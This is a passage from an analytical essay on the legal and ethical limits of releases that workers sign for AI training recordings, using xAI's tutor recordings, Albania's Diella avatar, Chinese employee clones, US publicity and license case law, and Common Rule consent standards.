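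This matters less to a tutor at xAI, because the company's job advertisements specify that it owns all work done in the job, so it presumably already owns the copyright in the footage. xAI needed the release because owning footage of someone doesn't automatically give a company the right to use that person's identity commercially.

### When the license holder is sold or goes bankrupt

A permanent license will often outlast the company that obtained it. American courts generally hold that the holder of a non-exclusive patent or copyright license can't transfer it without the owner's permission. Likeness licenses depend on state law, and courts have decided fewer cases about them, but the reasoning in the Glenn Miller case suggests many courts would apply a similar rule.

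Whether the sale of a company transfers its licenses depends on the sale's legal structure. If the buyer purchases the company's shares, the company still holds the licenses. If the buyer purchases only the company's assets, the company must transfer the licenses to the buyer, and a worker may be able to object unless the consent form made the license transferable.

Courts have disagreed about whether a merger transfers a license. In a 1979 case brought by PPG Industries, a federal appeals court held that patent licenses did not pass to the surviving company when the company that held them merged into it. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that no transfer takes place if the acquired company survives as a subsidiary. A federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion about a software license in 1991, so the result could depend on where a worker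 sues.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI may not have changed the licenses that tutors gave xAI. If xAI survived the purchase as a subsidiary, it most likely kept them. If SpaceX later absorbs xAI completely, or already has, a former tutor could argue that a license without the word "transferable" did not pass to SpaceX.

The argument would have little practical value because xAI could grant SpaceX a sublicense, which the form expressly allows. SpaceX also owns the satellite internet service Starlink, so a tutor who agreed to help a chatbot company could end up helping to train an avatar that handles broadband complaints. The purchase doesn't release xAI from its promises, and if SpaceX has taken over xAI's contracts, it should have taken over those promises too.

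Bankruptcy is harder on workers because the court can raise money for creditors by selling the licensed recordings. Lovo, a synthetic voice company that voice actors had sued, has gone bankrupt. If the release counts as an unfinished contract, a buyer must accept its limits along with its benefits, and the worker may be able to block the sale on the same grounds as any other transfer. But a royalty-free license may not count as unfinished, since the worker has already made the recording and the company has paid for it. The ordinary rules on transfer would then apply, and a worker who signed a form containing the word "transferable" would have very little basis for objecting.

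Under American bankruptcy law, when a company's privacy policy forbids the sale of customers' data, the court may appoint an ombudsman to examine a proposed sale. A court appointed one in 2025 when the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data. But this safeguard covers only information that people provide to obtain a product or service for personal or household use. A tutor provides a recording to earn a wage, so the safeguard does not cover it.

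### Ten dollars once, or two cents a minute

In March 2026 the Guardian reported some of the prices that people receive for this material. One was $0.50 for each minute of recorded speech, so someone who supplies 20 minutes earns $10 once. Another was a royalty of $0.02 for each minute of speech that customers generate with a person's voice. The number of generated minutes needed to match a single payment is the payment divided by the royalty:

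$10 ÷ $0.02 = 500 minutes

That is a little over eight hours of speech, about the length of an audiobook. The table applies the same royalty to the tutors' pay for half an hour of filming and to the $1,000 that the actor Adam Coy received for a one-year license. The last column assumes that 200 people contribute to a composite persona and split the royalty equally.

| Single payment | Minutes needed, one voice | Minutes needed, 200 people sharing |
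|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 500 | 100,000 |
| $17.50 (lowest tutor rate) | 875 | 175,000 |
| $32.50 (highest tutor rate) | 1,625 | 325,000 |
| $1,000.00 (Coy) | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |

A popular persona would reach most of these figures quickly. If 1,000 users each listened to a character for ten minutes a day, that would total 10,000 minutes daily. A person who supplied the whole voice would earn $10 in just over an hour and $73,000 in a year. If 200 people contributed equally, each would earn $365 a year, still more than ten times the highest tutor payment.

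Most voices would not become popular, however, and a voice that nobody chooses earns no royalties. Someone who needs $10 today may sensibly prefer the certain payment. On average, a $73,000 royalty is worth more than $10 if the voice has more than about a 1 in 7,300 chance of becoming as popular as the one above. The contributor cannot estimate that chance, but the company can see which voices its customers use.

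The two prices also pay for different uses. A developer that pays $10 for training data may mix it with thousands of hours from other people, and then no one could sensibly count how many generated minutes came from one contributor. The comparison is fair when a company clones a particular person. But a perpetual, sublicensable release can permit both uses for the lower price. A contributor who thinks $10 is reasonable for an anonymous share of a large collection may also have licensed a clone of their voice that customers can choose by name.

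### Two performers whose licenses had limits

Signing only a short license with a clear purpose helps a worker, but in practice such licenses have failed to limit how people's likenesses are used.

Adam Coy, who works in New York, had a one-year license, which on paper was much better than the tutors'. He still learned that a video was circulating in which his double claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. A time limit protects a performer's later income better than their reputation. Coy's limit controlled when the company could use his face, but not what his double could be made to say during that year, and the end of a license doesn't remove videos that customers have already posted.

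Anila Bisha, a well-known Albanian stage and screen actor, limited how long and for what purpose her face and voice could be used. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports from her court filing that she signed a contract in December 2024 allowing their use for one year, for a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Himara.gr's *Albania's AI Minister in court for impersonation* names the other party as a company called Aleat and gives the end date as December 31, 2025. Bisha says the contract also obliged state institutions to protect her personal data, including her image and voice, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

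The chatbot was called Diella, from the Albanian word for "sun". AFP's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026) reports that Bisha stood and spoke for hours without a break so that the developers could record every sound and movement of her mouth. She was happy with the result. Within a few months, Diella had handled nearly a million interactions and issued more than 36,000 documents, and people congratulated Bisha.

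On September 11, 2025, Bisha was at home watching Prime Minister Edi Rama present his new cabinet when he introduced Diella, her digital double, as a minister. He put the avatar in charge of public procurement, which he promised would become free of corruption. A week later the avatar addressed parliament by video, in traditional dress. In October Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, one for each of his party's members of parliament. Bisha says nobody had asked her about any of this. Strangers began calling her "Minister Diella", and she told AFP that people who disliked the prime minister now hated her.

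She had licensed her features for a very different role from the one they played in parliament. Mark Marku, who teaches journalism at the University of Tirana, told Shehu, "Together with the image, you do not sell your personality." A chatbot that explains how to renew a document doesn't suggest much about the politics of the person it resembles, but a minister speaks for a government, and an actor who appears to be one may lose work or friends over it.

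Rama promoted Diella in September 2025, while Bisha's contract was still running, so Bisha's complaint about the promotion is that it used her likeness for a purpose outside what she had agreed to. She says that from January 2026 the government had no permission to use her face for anything, even the original chatbot. The government did not reply to her messages, and in February she went to court to stop the use of her likeness and seek €1 million in damages.

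The government's press office called the lawsuit "nonsense" but said it welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. The government denies having used the actor's likeness improperly, according to The Star's *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"* (2026). It cites no clause in either reply that would allow the ministerial role. An agreement for a chatbot on one website is a poor basis for using her likeness in a speech to parliament, though the government might argue that Diella the minister is a later version of Diella the assistant.

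Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the case is mainly about personal data. Albanian law follows EU standards, and Peppo said that any use beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach. If Bisha's description of the contract is correct, she has a strong case. The size of her claim is harder to justify. Her lawyer, Aranit Roshi, defended it to Reuters by saying that penalties for state institutions can reach €21 million, but a penalty for an institution isn't a measure of one person's loss.

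On February 23, 2026, the administrative court rejected her request to suspend the use of her image while the case continued. The ruling, the latest reported in her dispute, did not decide whether the government broke the contract. Roshi said then that the main suit would follow within days.

In a later and more widely reported ruling on a different question, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the virtual minister by opposition members of parliament, as Sheshi's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën e PD për “Diellën”, lë në fuqi vendimin* (2026) reported on October 8. The court reasoned that the disputed provisions of the presidential decrees did not lay down general legal rules and that no new ministry had been created, according to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026). A government can have the power to appoint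 a virtual minister and still lack permission to give it Bisha's face, though Rama may treat the ruling as a victory for Diella.

Bisha also discovered that the state agency behind Diella had filed a patent on her image and voice without telling her, according to AFP's *Actor behind Albania's AI 'minister' wants her face back*. Patents protect inventions, so the filing may have been an application for a trademark or a registered design. She says it has affected her ability to work. If the agency obtained exclusive rights in the character, other clients might hesitate to hire her because she looks exactly like it.

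Her experience is discouraging for anyone who relies on careful drafting. She was better known than most data workers, had a lawyer, and by her account had a contract limited to one product for one year. The government still had the avatar and could keep using it unless a court ordered it to stop. But the limits were worth having, because without them she would have had to argue that a broad permission didn't mean what it appeared to mean.

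### Clones that stay after the employee leaves

An employer that keeps a clone can still use a worker's voice or habits after it stops paying for them. Li Yao, a former video editor in China, resigned and later found that her old company was using an AI clone of her voice in its advertisements. Caixin Global reports that she had not agreed to this, but its English account is an AI-generated summary of its own article, so it is weak evidence for the details. She spends her evenings scrolling through videos to find and report the clone, and new advertisements soon replace the ones that are taken down.

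Li had signed no license for the clone, so she has a legal argument against its use. Chinese lawyers told Caixin that an employment contract doesn't automatically give a company indefinite AI use of a worker's personal information. A synthetic voice that people recognize as a particular person may also infringe that person's rights under China's Civil Code. Lawsuits are still slow and expensive, and ordinary people seldom win much. But if Li had signed a valid perpetual release covering her voice, the same advertisements might have been lawful, and she would have no reason to spend her evenings searching for them.

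After a human resources specialist left a game media company in Shandong, the company trained a "digital avatar" of the specialist to keep doing some of their work. The Jerusalem Post reports that the avatar answers questions, invites candidates to interviews, and makes slides and spreadsheets. It can follow only simple instructions, and a current employee called it "a bit clumsy". The employee said the former colleague had consented.

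This is weak evidence of consent, since it comes from someone who still works for the company, not the man himself. The report doesn't mention whether the company paid him, when the permission ends, or whether he can stop the avatar from writing to candidates in his style. He could reasonably have agreed to a short test while leaving on good terms, without meaning to let the company use his working habits for 20 years.

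As with Meta's tracking software, his consent couldn't cover the colleagues he wrote to. Chinese lawyers warned that the chat histories and work emails used to train such replicas are personal information, and that any private messages they contain may be legally sensitive. A human resources specialist's messages are likely to include other people's salaries, illnesses and complaints.

Some Chinese workers have stopped relying on permission. An open-source tool called colleague.skill imitates a colleague from the digital records they leave behind. Within a week of its appearance, someone released anti-distillation.skill, which, according to Caixin Global, rewrites a worker's documents so that the company receives "correct but useless nonsense" while the worker privately keeps the real knowledge. This is a poor way to settle a dispute over a license, but it understandably appeals to people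 who expect the company to keep whatever they hand over. The tool would not have helped Li, because her employer needed only a sample of her voice.

### How American courts read a broad release

The best-known American decision on a broad release is harsh. In 1975 the photographer Garry Gross took nude photographs of Brooke Shields, then a ten-year-old model, for a Playboy Press publication. Her mother signed forms allowing the pictures to be used "for any purpose whatsoever". By 1980 Shields was a famous actress. She learned that the photographs had appeared in a French magazine, tried to buy the negatives, and sued to stop further use.

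In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), New York's highest court ruled by four votes to three that Shields could not cancel the permission her mother had given when Shields was a child. The majority held that New York's privacy statute made a parent's written consent binding. A ban on using the photographs in pornographic publications remained in place, but Gross could otherwise continue to sell them. The majority advised other parents to limit the uses they authorize when they sign.

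An adult tutor would start from a weaker position than Shields, because the tutor signed personally. The decision shows that a New York court won't cancel a release merely because the signer's life has changed and the pictures have become embarrassing. But the majority accepted that a release protects its holder only as far as the consent extends, so a tutor could still dispute what the consent covered.

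In *Russell v. Marboro Books* (1959), a New York trial court found that a broad release had limits. Mary Jane Russell, a successful fashion model, posed in bed with a book for a bookshop chain's advertisement. Her release allowed unrestricted use of the picture for advertising and gave up any right to approve the result. The chain passed the photograph to a maker of bed sheets, which altered it so that Russell appeared to be reading a pornographic book and added suggestive text.

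The judge rejected the sheet maker's defense that Russell had signed a release. The judge reasoned that if a company changes the situation, emphasis or context of a picture enough, it becomes a different picture, and the original consent doesn't cover it. Russell could therefore pursue her claim, even though the release she had signed included the word "unrestricted".

The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Gross wanted to sell the photographs that Shields's mother knew he had taken, whereas the sheet maker used a picture that showed Russell doing something she had never done. Shields's mother had also signed a form that expressly allowed Gross to show her daughter "distorted in character, or form". Russell had agreed to unrestricted use of her picture, but not to that kind of change.

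An AI persona looks more like Russell's case. A digital replica performs scenes the worker never performed and speaks sentences they never said, so nearly everything except the face has changed. A worker who signed a general release for "recordings" or "photographs" could argue that the replica is no longer what they licensed. But *Russell* was decided by a single trial judge, and a company can weaken the argument by adding a sentence to the release that permits alteration, synthetic speech and fictional roles. The worker must also show that the persona still counts as their likeness, which would be very difficult for a tutor who sees their own gestures in Ani.

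A release may also be signed before anyone expects the technology it is later used for, and courts in copyright cases have split over whether such agreements cover the new use. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a license to televise a film containing a song did not cover videocassettes, which had no known home market when the parties signed. Ten years later, in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney*, another appeals court read a 1939 license to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in Disney's film *Fantasia* as broad enough to include video. The court gave the words their ordinary meaning, without presuming in favor of either side.

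These cases could help someone who signed a film or photography release in 1995 and now finds a company using the footage or photos to clone them. They are less useful to a tutor who signed in 2025, because everyone involved knew the recordings were for AI. Some marketplaces also avoid the dispute by claiming rights in media "now known or hereafter developed", a phrase people can agree to without being able to picture what it includes.

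### When the terms are too unfair to enforce

A worker whose release clearly covers the new use can still ask a court to find the release unconscionable and refuse to enforce it. American courts usually look for both an unfair process, such as a standard form the signer could not negotiate, and terms that heavily favor the other side. In California and several other states, the more unfair one of these is, the less unfair the other has to be.

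The tutors could make a reasonable case that the process was unfair. xAI wrote the form and asked employees to sign it before the meeting where a lawyer explained the project. The later note about a "job requirement" would help less, because courts judge unfairness as of the time of signing. The tutors could also argue that the terms were unfair because as little as $17.50 is a very low price for permanent use of someone's face in commercial products, with the right to pass that permission to others.

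But courts seldom strike down a contract just because one side paid too little. Many of the tutors' recordings may have been worth very little to xAI, which would defend the price by describing each one as a tiny part of a training set. The launch of Ani wouldn't prove that the terms were unfair three months earlier, unless the tutors could show that xAI was already planning such a character and kept it from them. Even a sympathetic judge might strike out only one term, such as the right to sublicense, and enforce the rest. This defense is most promising for a worker whose employer relied on a form meant for anonymous training data to make a recognizable double. A few states have made some of these arguments unnecessary by refusing to enforce certain vague licenses for digital replicas.

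### Why companies want a final answer

License holders have good reasons to dislike releases that expire or that workers can cancel. A film studio can't reshoot a finished film whenever an extra withdraws consent. An AI developer may combine recordings from thousands of people, and if each of them could demand changes at any time, investors couldn't be sure the product would still exist the following year. Tracking thousands of expiry dates also costs money, some of which would come out of what the company pays contributors. A worker who wants a larger payment now may be glad to sell a permanent license.

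This argument is persuasive for letting a company keep what it has already made, but much weaker for letting it make anything it likes in the future. xAI could keep a finished speech model in service without having the right to create a new companion from the same tutor's footage in 2035. A developer also doesn't need to sublicense the original video to protect its investment in a model it has already trained.

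A release could be permanent for named products and temporary for everything else, which would give companies most of the certainty they ask for. It might let a developer keep using a particular speech model indefinitely but require a new agreement, with a new payment, before anyone cloned the worker or used the recordings for a different character. The company would know when it signed that it would not lose its existing product. The worker would not have to guess what the company might want to build ten years later, and could refuse if it was another persona like Ani.

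## Research ethics standards for reusing recordings

Medical researchers faced the problem of when to ask for consent again long before AI companies did. For example, a researcher may propose using thousands of blood samples that a hospital holds from a heart study for dementia research that the donors have never heard of. In the United States, the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research involving people, sets out when researchers must ask donors again. The rule almost certainly did not apply to Project Skippy, but it is a useful comparison because its drafters had to decide how much people need to know before they agree to uses that nobody has planned yet.

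### When researchers need an IRB's approval

An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on people before it starts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), which contains the Common Rule, a board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board can approve a project, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials can't overrule a rejection.

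An institutional review board (IRB) checks, among other things, that the risks to participants are reasonable and that the researchers will ask for consent properly. It is not supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying the findings. The board could therefore ask whether filming might embarrass the tutors, but not whether a jealous, flirtatious AI companion would be bad for its users.

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The rule normally doesn't apply to a company that films its staff at its own expense to improve its own product, because the work has no federal support. The company can usually also argue that it wants a better product, not general knowledge, though this argument is weaker for a company like Meta,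 which published a detailed paper about its recordings. The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but selling to the government doesn't bring a company's other projects under the rule.

States can go further, as Maryland does by applying the federal standards to all research on people, whoever pays for it. In 2014 two law professors accused Facebook of breaking the Maryland law by experimenting on its users' moods, but no court settled whether that kind of product testing counts as research. It would be similarly uncertain whether the law covered a tutor who recorded from home in Baltimore.

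### Which recordings researchers can reuse without asking

The Common Rule protects people a researcher deals with directly and people whose "identifiable private information" a researcher uses. Information is private if the person reasonably expected that nobody was watching or recording, or if they provided it for a specific purpose and reasonably expected that it would not become public. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or can "readily" find out.

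The tutors knew they were on camera, so only the second kind of privacy could apply. To claim it, they could cite the engineer's assurance about production, and xAI could cite the form in response. The video is plainly identifiable. Movement data is a harder case. Chapariniya, Vuillecard and colleagues often identified people from it, but they needed a specially trained model and other recordings of the same people, so they arguably did not do so "readily". The rule's drafters evidently expected what counts as identifiable to change, because they required federal agencies to reconsider it at least every four years.

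Under the Common Rule, researchers can reuse identifiable private information without consent if it is publicly available, so the rule would be little help to the podcasters who are suing Nvidia. Researchers also don't need consent if they record the information in a form that doesn't readily reveal who it came from, don't contact those people and don't try to identify them.

That second exemption works well enough for blood test results, but it leaves a large gap for AI personas. A laboratory could turn the tutors' video into movement data, leave out the names and use it to animate any character. The original consent form would have to mention this possibility, but nobody would have to ask the tutors about the character. Removing the tutors' names would not have resolved their discomfort with Ani.

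The first recording might also be exempt from most of the Common Rule. An exemption covers brief, harmless activities with adults who agree in advance, including activities on camera. If disclosing identifiable recordings could harm the people in them, an IRB has to check only the privacy protections. The exemption doesn't apply if the researcher has reason to think participants will find the activity offensive or embarrassing, so it is doubtful that it covers asking people to discuss how they secretly manipulate others. Federal funding would not automatically have given the tutors the rule's full protection.

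### What broad consent has to include

Ordinary informed consent covers a particular study. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that in 2017 regulators added an alternative called broad consent, which lets researchers ask about later studies when they ask about the first. Broad consent covers only storing identifiable material and using it in later research, so researchers still need ordinary consent for the study they are recruiting for.

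Anyone who asks for broad consent must provide:

- a general description of the types of research, detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow
- a description of the information, whether researchers may share it, and what types of institution may use it
- the period of storage and use, which may be indefinite
- a warning that the person won't hear about particular studies and might have refused some of them, unless the researchers plan to provide those details
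- the foreseeable risks, any benefits and the extent of confidentiality
- a statement that people may refuse or stop without penalty
- a contact for questions and complaints

The warning is unusually candid. Few commercial releases tell people that they may come to dislike what they have agreed to.

Before researchers start a later study under the broad consent exemption, an IRB must confirm that the study falls within what people agreed to. The board can't drop any of the items that broad consent must include. If someone has refused broad consent, the board also can't allow researchers to use that person's identifiable material without consent.

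The duty to respect refusals gives institutions a reason to avoid asking for broad consent, because they would have to track everyone who said no, perhaps for decades. An institution that never asks can remove the names or request a waiver of consent for low-risk research. Some universities don't offer broad consent at all, so the procedure is a better guide to what regulators consider acceptable than to what researchers usually do.

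The Common Rule requires researchers who collect biological samples to tell people, where appropriate, that the samples may produce commercial profit and whether they will share in it. It has no such requirement for faces or voices. A broader requirement is that researchers provide whatever information a reasonable person would want, and most people would want to know that a company plans to sell a character with their likeness.

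### Employees as research subjects

Researchers may ask for consent only in circumstances that give people enough opportunity to discuss and consider the request and that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". An IRB can shorten a consent form for low-risk research but can't relax this requirement.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) addresses the workplace in its *Informed Consent FAQs*. Employees may worry that their answer will affect a performance review or promotion, and HHS treats this as a problem even if they are mistaken. It defines coercion as an overt or implicit threat that one person intentionally makes to another. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees* (2025) goes further and advises that coercion need not be intentional or even explicitly felt. This is a very broad use of the word, since it could include a threat that nobody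 made or noticed. But it is sensible advice for recruitment, because an IRB can't find out what a manager privately intends. The university recommends that someone other than a supervisor recruit employees and obtain their consent.

*Research Involving Employees as Subjects*, a University of Nebraska Medical Center policy, forbids making research participation part of anyone's job. *Employees as Research Participants*, an article in a research ethics journal, says that refusing or withdrawing should have no effect on hiring, promotion or other benefits. xAI's approach conflicted with these standards from the start, because its advertisements made recording a basic duty of the job.

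xAI could reply that recording was the work it hired tutors to do, which is a fair point about people who read the advertisement before applying. But HHS's guidance on students shows why even they may not have agreed to every project. Some universities keep a pool of students who are willing to take part in studies that nobody has chosen yet. HHS advises that joining the pool isn't legal consent to a study, because the students don't yet know what it involves. They must be free to decline each one without penalty. Where a course requires participation, the university must offer other work that takes similar time and effort. A tutor who accepts a job that includes recording is in much the same position as a student who joins the pool.

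HHS advises researchers to consider asking for consent again if the plan or the risks change, or if a long time passes between the signature and the start of the study.

### Waivers of legal rights

The Common Rule bans "exculpatory language", through which people give up legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence. Officials have disagreed about how much the ban covers. A letter republished as HHS's *Exculpatory Language in Informed Consent Documents* (1996) lists examples of banned wording, including one that asks donors to "give up all claim to personal benefit from commercial or other use" of their samples. Researchers could instead write that they have no plans to pay the donor if a product results. This leaves any legal claim intact, though the donor might still end up with nothing.

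In 2011 HHS and the Food and Drug Administration proposed the opposite in a draft, *Guidance on Exculpatory Language in Informed Consent*. Under the draft, a waiver is exculpatory only if it frees someone from blame or fault. Giving up a share of the profits doesn't do that, so the draft lists nearly the same sentence as acceptable. It would still ban a waiver of compensation for injuries. The guidance was to replace the 1996 letter only once it was final, and HHS's website still marks it as a draft.

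A "royalty-free" license is close to the disputed wording. If the form made tutors give up every claim to commercial benefit, an IRB might object under the 1996 letter but probably would not under the 2011 draft. Both documents would prohibit a clause releasing xAI from liability for negligently leaking the videos.

### How the Skippy release compares

In the table, xAI's form, the April meeting and the later note count as one consent process because HHS doesn't consider a signed form adequate by itself.

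| Requirement | What reporters found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State how long the data may be used | The license is perpetual | Met |
| Provide a contact for questions | A slide listed several | Probably met |
| Allow discussion before people agree | xAI asked for signatures before the meeting | Probably failed |
| Make clear that refusal carries no penalty | A note called providing data a job requirement | Failed |
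| Describe later uses well enough for people to expect them | Avatars and commercial products | Probably failed for Ani |
| Describe who else may use the data | xAI may sublicense it, but reports name no types of recipient | Unknown |
| Warn that people might have refused some later uses | Not reported | Unknown |
| Describe risks and confidentiality | Not reported | Unknown |
| Avoid waivers of legal rights | Nobody has published the full form | Unknown |

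The much-criticized word "perpetual" is one of the few parts of the release that would meet the Common Rule, which allows indefinite use as long as people know about it and have a reasonable idea of what the use will be. A permanent license to train customer service avatars would therefore be easier to defend than a one-year license to make anything.

The process failed most clearly in how it handled refusal. Even if the unpublished form said participation was voluntary, xAI's later note about a job requirement contradicted it. Several tutors apparently did opt out, but the process was still inadequate because the rule requires researchers to tell everyone that they can refuse without penalty, so that no one has to risk refusing to find out. An IRB would also have expected the form to answer the tutors' question about withdrawing.

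The result for Ani is less certain. A person who hears that a company is making avatars for users to talk to would expect a talking avatar, possibly a flirtatious one. They would be much less likely to expect a character who undresses and describes sex. If xAI already had such a character in mind when it recorded the tutors, it should have told them. If the idea came later, an IRB would probably have required xAI to ask for their consent again.

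### Blood taken for a diabetes study

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai, a tribe living at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, asked John Martin to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin was an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), he approached the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the tribe probably wouldn't be interested in that, but she almost immediately applied for a grant to study it.

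Researchers took blood from more than 200 people between 1990 and 1992. They soon concluded that diabetes was spreading too fast for genes to explain it, but they and others kept using the samples. They produced at least four doctoral dissertations, as well as papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. In 2003 a tribal member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's dissertation defense and asked how he had obtained permission to use the blood. She received no clear answer, and the tribe then banished the university and its employees from the reservation.

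The written consent form was broader than the tribe's understanding of it. The New York Times reported in 2010 that the form referred to research on "behavioral/medical disorders". That phrase could include schizophrenia, but it would be hard to read it as including the migration of people's ancestors. The tutors of Project Skippy had a similar problem, because what they signed was broader than what the engineer told them.

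No court decided whether the researchers had broken the terms of the consent. A trial judge threw out the claims because the tribe's letters demanding compensation did not contain enough supporting facts, and an appeals court reversed the dismissal in 2008. The university settled in April 2010 and returned the remaining blood. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, put the payment at $700,000 to 41 tribe members, or about $17,000 each, and note that the settlement left open a difficult question for genetic research.

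Research on the stored samples did not physically harm the donors. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argues that researchers should count harm to a group, its culture and its members' dignity as real risks. The analogy with recordings is strongest for these non-physical harms. A tutor who finds that their gestures animate an AI sexual companion may have lost no money and suffered no public embarrassment, but can still have a serious complaint about being made part of it.

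The idea of group harm applies less easily to the tutors, who were coworkers rather than a people with a common history, and an insult to one of them was not an insult to all. A persona built from recordings of Igbo speakers might be closer to the Havasupai case. If it mocked Igbo customs in a recognizably Igbo voice, it could offend many people who had never signed anything, and the speakers' consent would not resolve those people's complaint.

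Returning recordings would also achieve less than returning blood samples, because a company can give back a video file and keep a perfect copy. A laboratory that returns a vial of blood no longer has the blood, although it keeps any data it has already extracted.

### John Moore's cells

John Moore had hairy cell leukemia, and in 1976 his doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had already arranged to use part of it for research. For the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, believing his health required it. Golde used Moore's cells to develop a cell line, which the university patented in 1984. A biotechnology company agreed to pay Golde and the university at least $330,000 over three years, and Golde also acquired rights to shares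 in the company.

In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court had to assume that Moore's account was true. It held that a doctor who asks for consent to treatment must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect his medical judgment, so Moore could sue his doctor, Golde, for not doing so. But Moore could not sue for the theft of his cells, because the majority doubted that he still owned them after they left his body and feared that such claims would expose scientists to liability when they had no way of knowing how a sample was obtained.

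One of the dissenting judges, Stanley Mosk, thought the right to disclosure was worth little by itself because it allows patients to refuse, but not to make their consent conditional on a share of the profits. A tutor who receives full information about a persona and a standard royalty-free form has the same limited choice.

The ruling on disclosure would not help the tutors much, because it depends on the trust that patients place in their doctors, and American law doesn't normally expect an employer to put its staff's interests first. xAI had also disclosed that it wanted to make commercial products, whereas Moore didn't know that his doctor had any commercial interest. Some tutors lacked information about the character, not about the commercial purpose.

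The ruling on ownership is less discouraging for workers than it first appears. Moore had compared his cells to a person's likeness, which American law often protects from commercial use. The majority rejected the comparison because the proteins that made his cells valuable, "unlike a name or a face", are the same in everyone. That reason doesn't apply to an AI persona with a worker's face. A model that has learned from hundreds of people how listeners nod is closer to the cells, because the company wants something that nearly everybody does and the tutor supplied only one example of it.

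### Whether anyone can agree to unknown uses

Broad consent assumes that people can make an informed decision about a category of future uses. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that this is possible with generative AI. Their example is a voice actor who allows recordings to be used for audiobook narration. A model trained on those recordings could also produce hate speech, a political endorsement or financial advice in the actor's voice. No consent form could list every possible output, and even the model's developers can't predict them precisely. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people can consent to the initial use of their data but not, in any meaningful way, to the many outputs that may follow.

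They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which someone exercises control over their data by consenting and has less control afterwards. A synthetic double may express opinions that the person it copies finds repugnant, and other people may believe it. But many free choices restrict later ones. An actor who accepts the role of a famous villain may play villains for the rest of their career, and people still accept that the actor could agree to the part. The trap is more worrying when people can't tell which later choices they are giving up.

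If informed consent required foreseeing every result, film actors couldn't give it, because they can't foresee every review or joke that a performance will inspire. They do need to know roughly what kind of film it is. A voice actor could likewise agree to audiobooks, and exclude politics and advertising, without knowing any of the sentences that the model will read. The company would still have to enforce those exclusions. Unpredictable outputs are a much stronger objection to a release that covers every commercial product, because such a release gives the worker no basis for judging the risk.

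Pistilli and Trevelin mention another account of consent, which Catherine Flick developed from the work of the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill. On this account, people who consent waive particular expectations about how others will behave. An actor who licenses a voice clone gives up the normal expectation that nobody will copy their voice, but can still expect that the clone won't be used in elections. This makes broad consent easier to defend, because workers need to understand only which protections they are giving up.

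Someone also has to judge doubtful cases. Suppose tutors agreed to the use of their recordings for "animated assistants that answer questions and make conversation". Two years later, the company wants to add a character that teaches French and another that plays a jealous girlfriend. Under a system modeled on the Common Rule, a board would ask whether a reasonable person who read that description would have expected each character. It could approve the teacher and require new consent for the girlfriend. This would spare the tutors a request for every new product without letting the company decide for itself what they had agreed to.

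The Common Rule requires only one member of a review board to come from outside the institution, and it doesn't require any to be chosen by the people whose data is at stake. A company that appointed four of its own employees and a professor friendly to the company might formally satisfy the rule. A board for persona recordings would be more credible if the workers chose some of its members. It would also be more credible if it could consider how the finished character behaves, although the Common Rule discourages boards from doing so.

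Broad consent is also a compromise for cases where asking again is difficult. A tissue bank may hold samples from half a million people, many of whom have moved or died. xAI's Project Skippy recorded a little over 200 people who worked for the company and read its messages. When xAI released Ani about three months later, it probably still employed most of them and could have asked them for consent again.

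## When a synthetic persona legally counts as the worker

A company that uses a worker's recordings for a new character without asking again may face no legal consequences unless the worker can show that the character uses their identity. In the United States, this usually means suing under the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. Each state has its own version, and some protect much less than others. Judges developed the right largely in disputes over singers, actors and advertisements, and are now applying it to AI voices.

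### What a worker has to prove

Under California's common-law right of publicity, plaintiffs must prove that the defendant used their identity without their consent and gained an advantage by doing so, and that they suffered harm.

Advantage is usually the easiest to prove, since a company that sells subscriptions to a talking character is making money from it. Consent depends on the release, which courts sometimes read more narrowly than its wording suggests. Harm is fairly easy to show for a voice artist who loses work to a clone, and a tutor with no acting career can still claim for distress. Identity is the hardest to prove when the character has a different name, a different face or a voice blended from hundreds of people.

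California also has a statute, Civil Code section 3344, that applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. A successful plaintiff receives at least $750, or actual damages if they are higher, plus the defendant's profits from the use. But the loser pays the winner's legal fees, which is a serious risk for a tutor who sues an AI company over half an hour of video.

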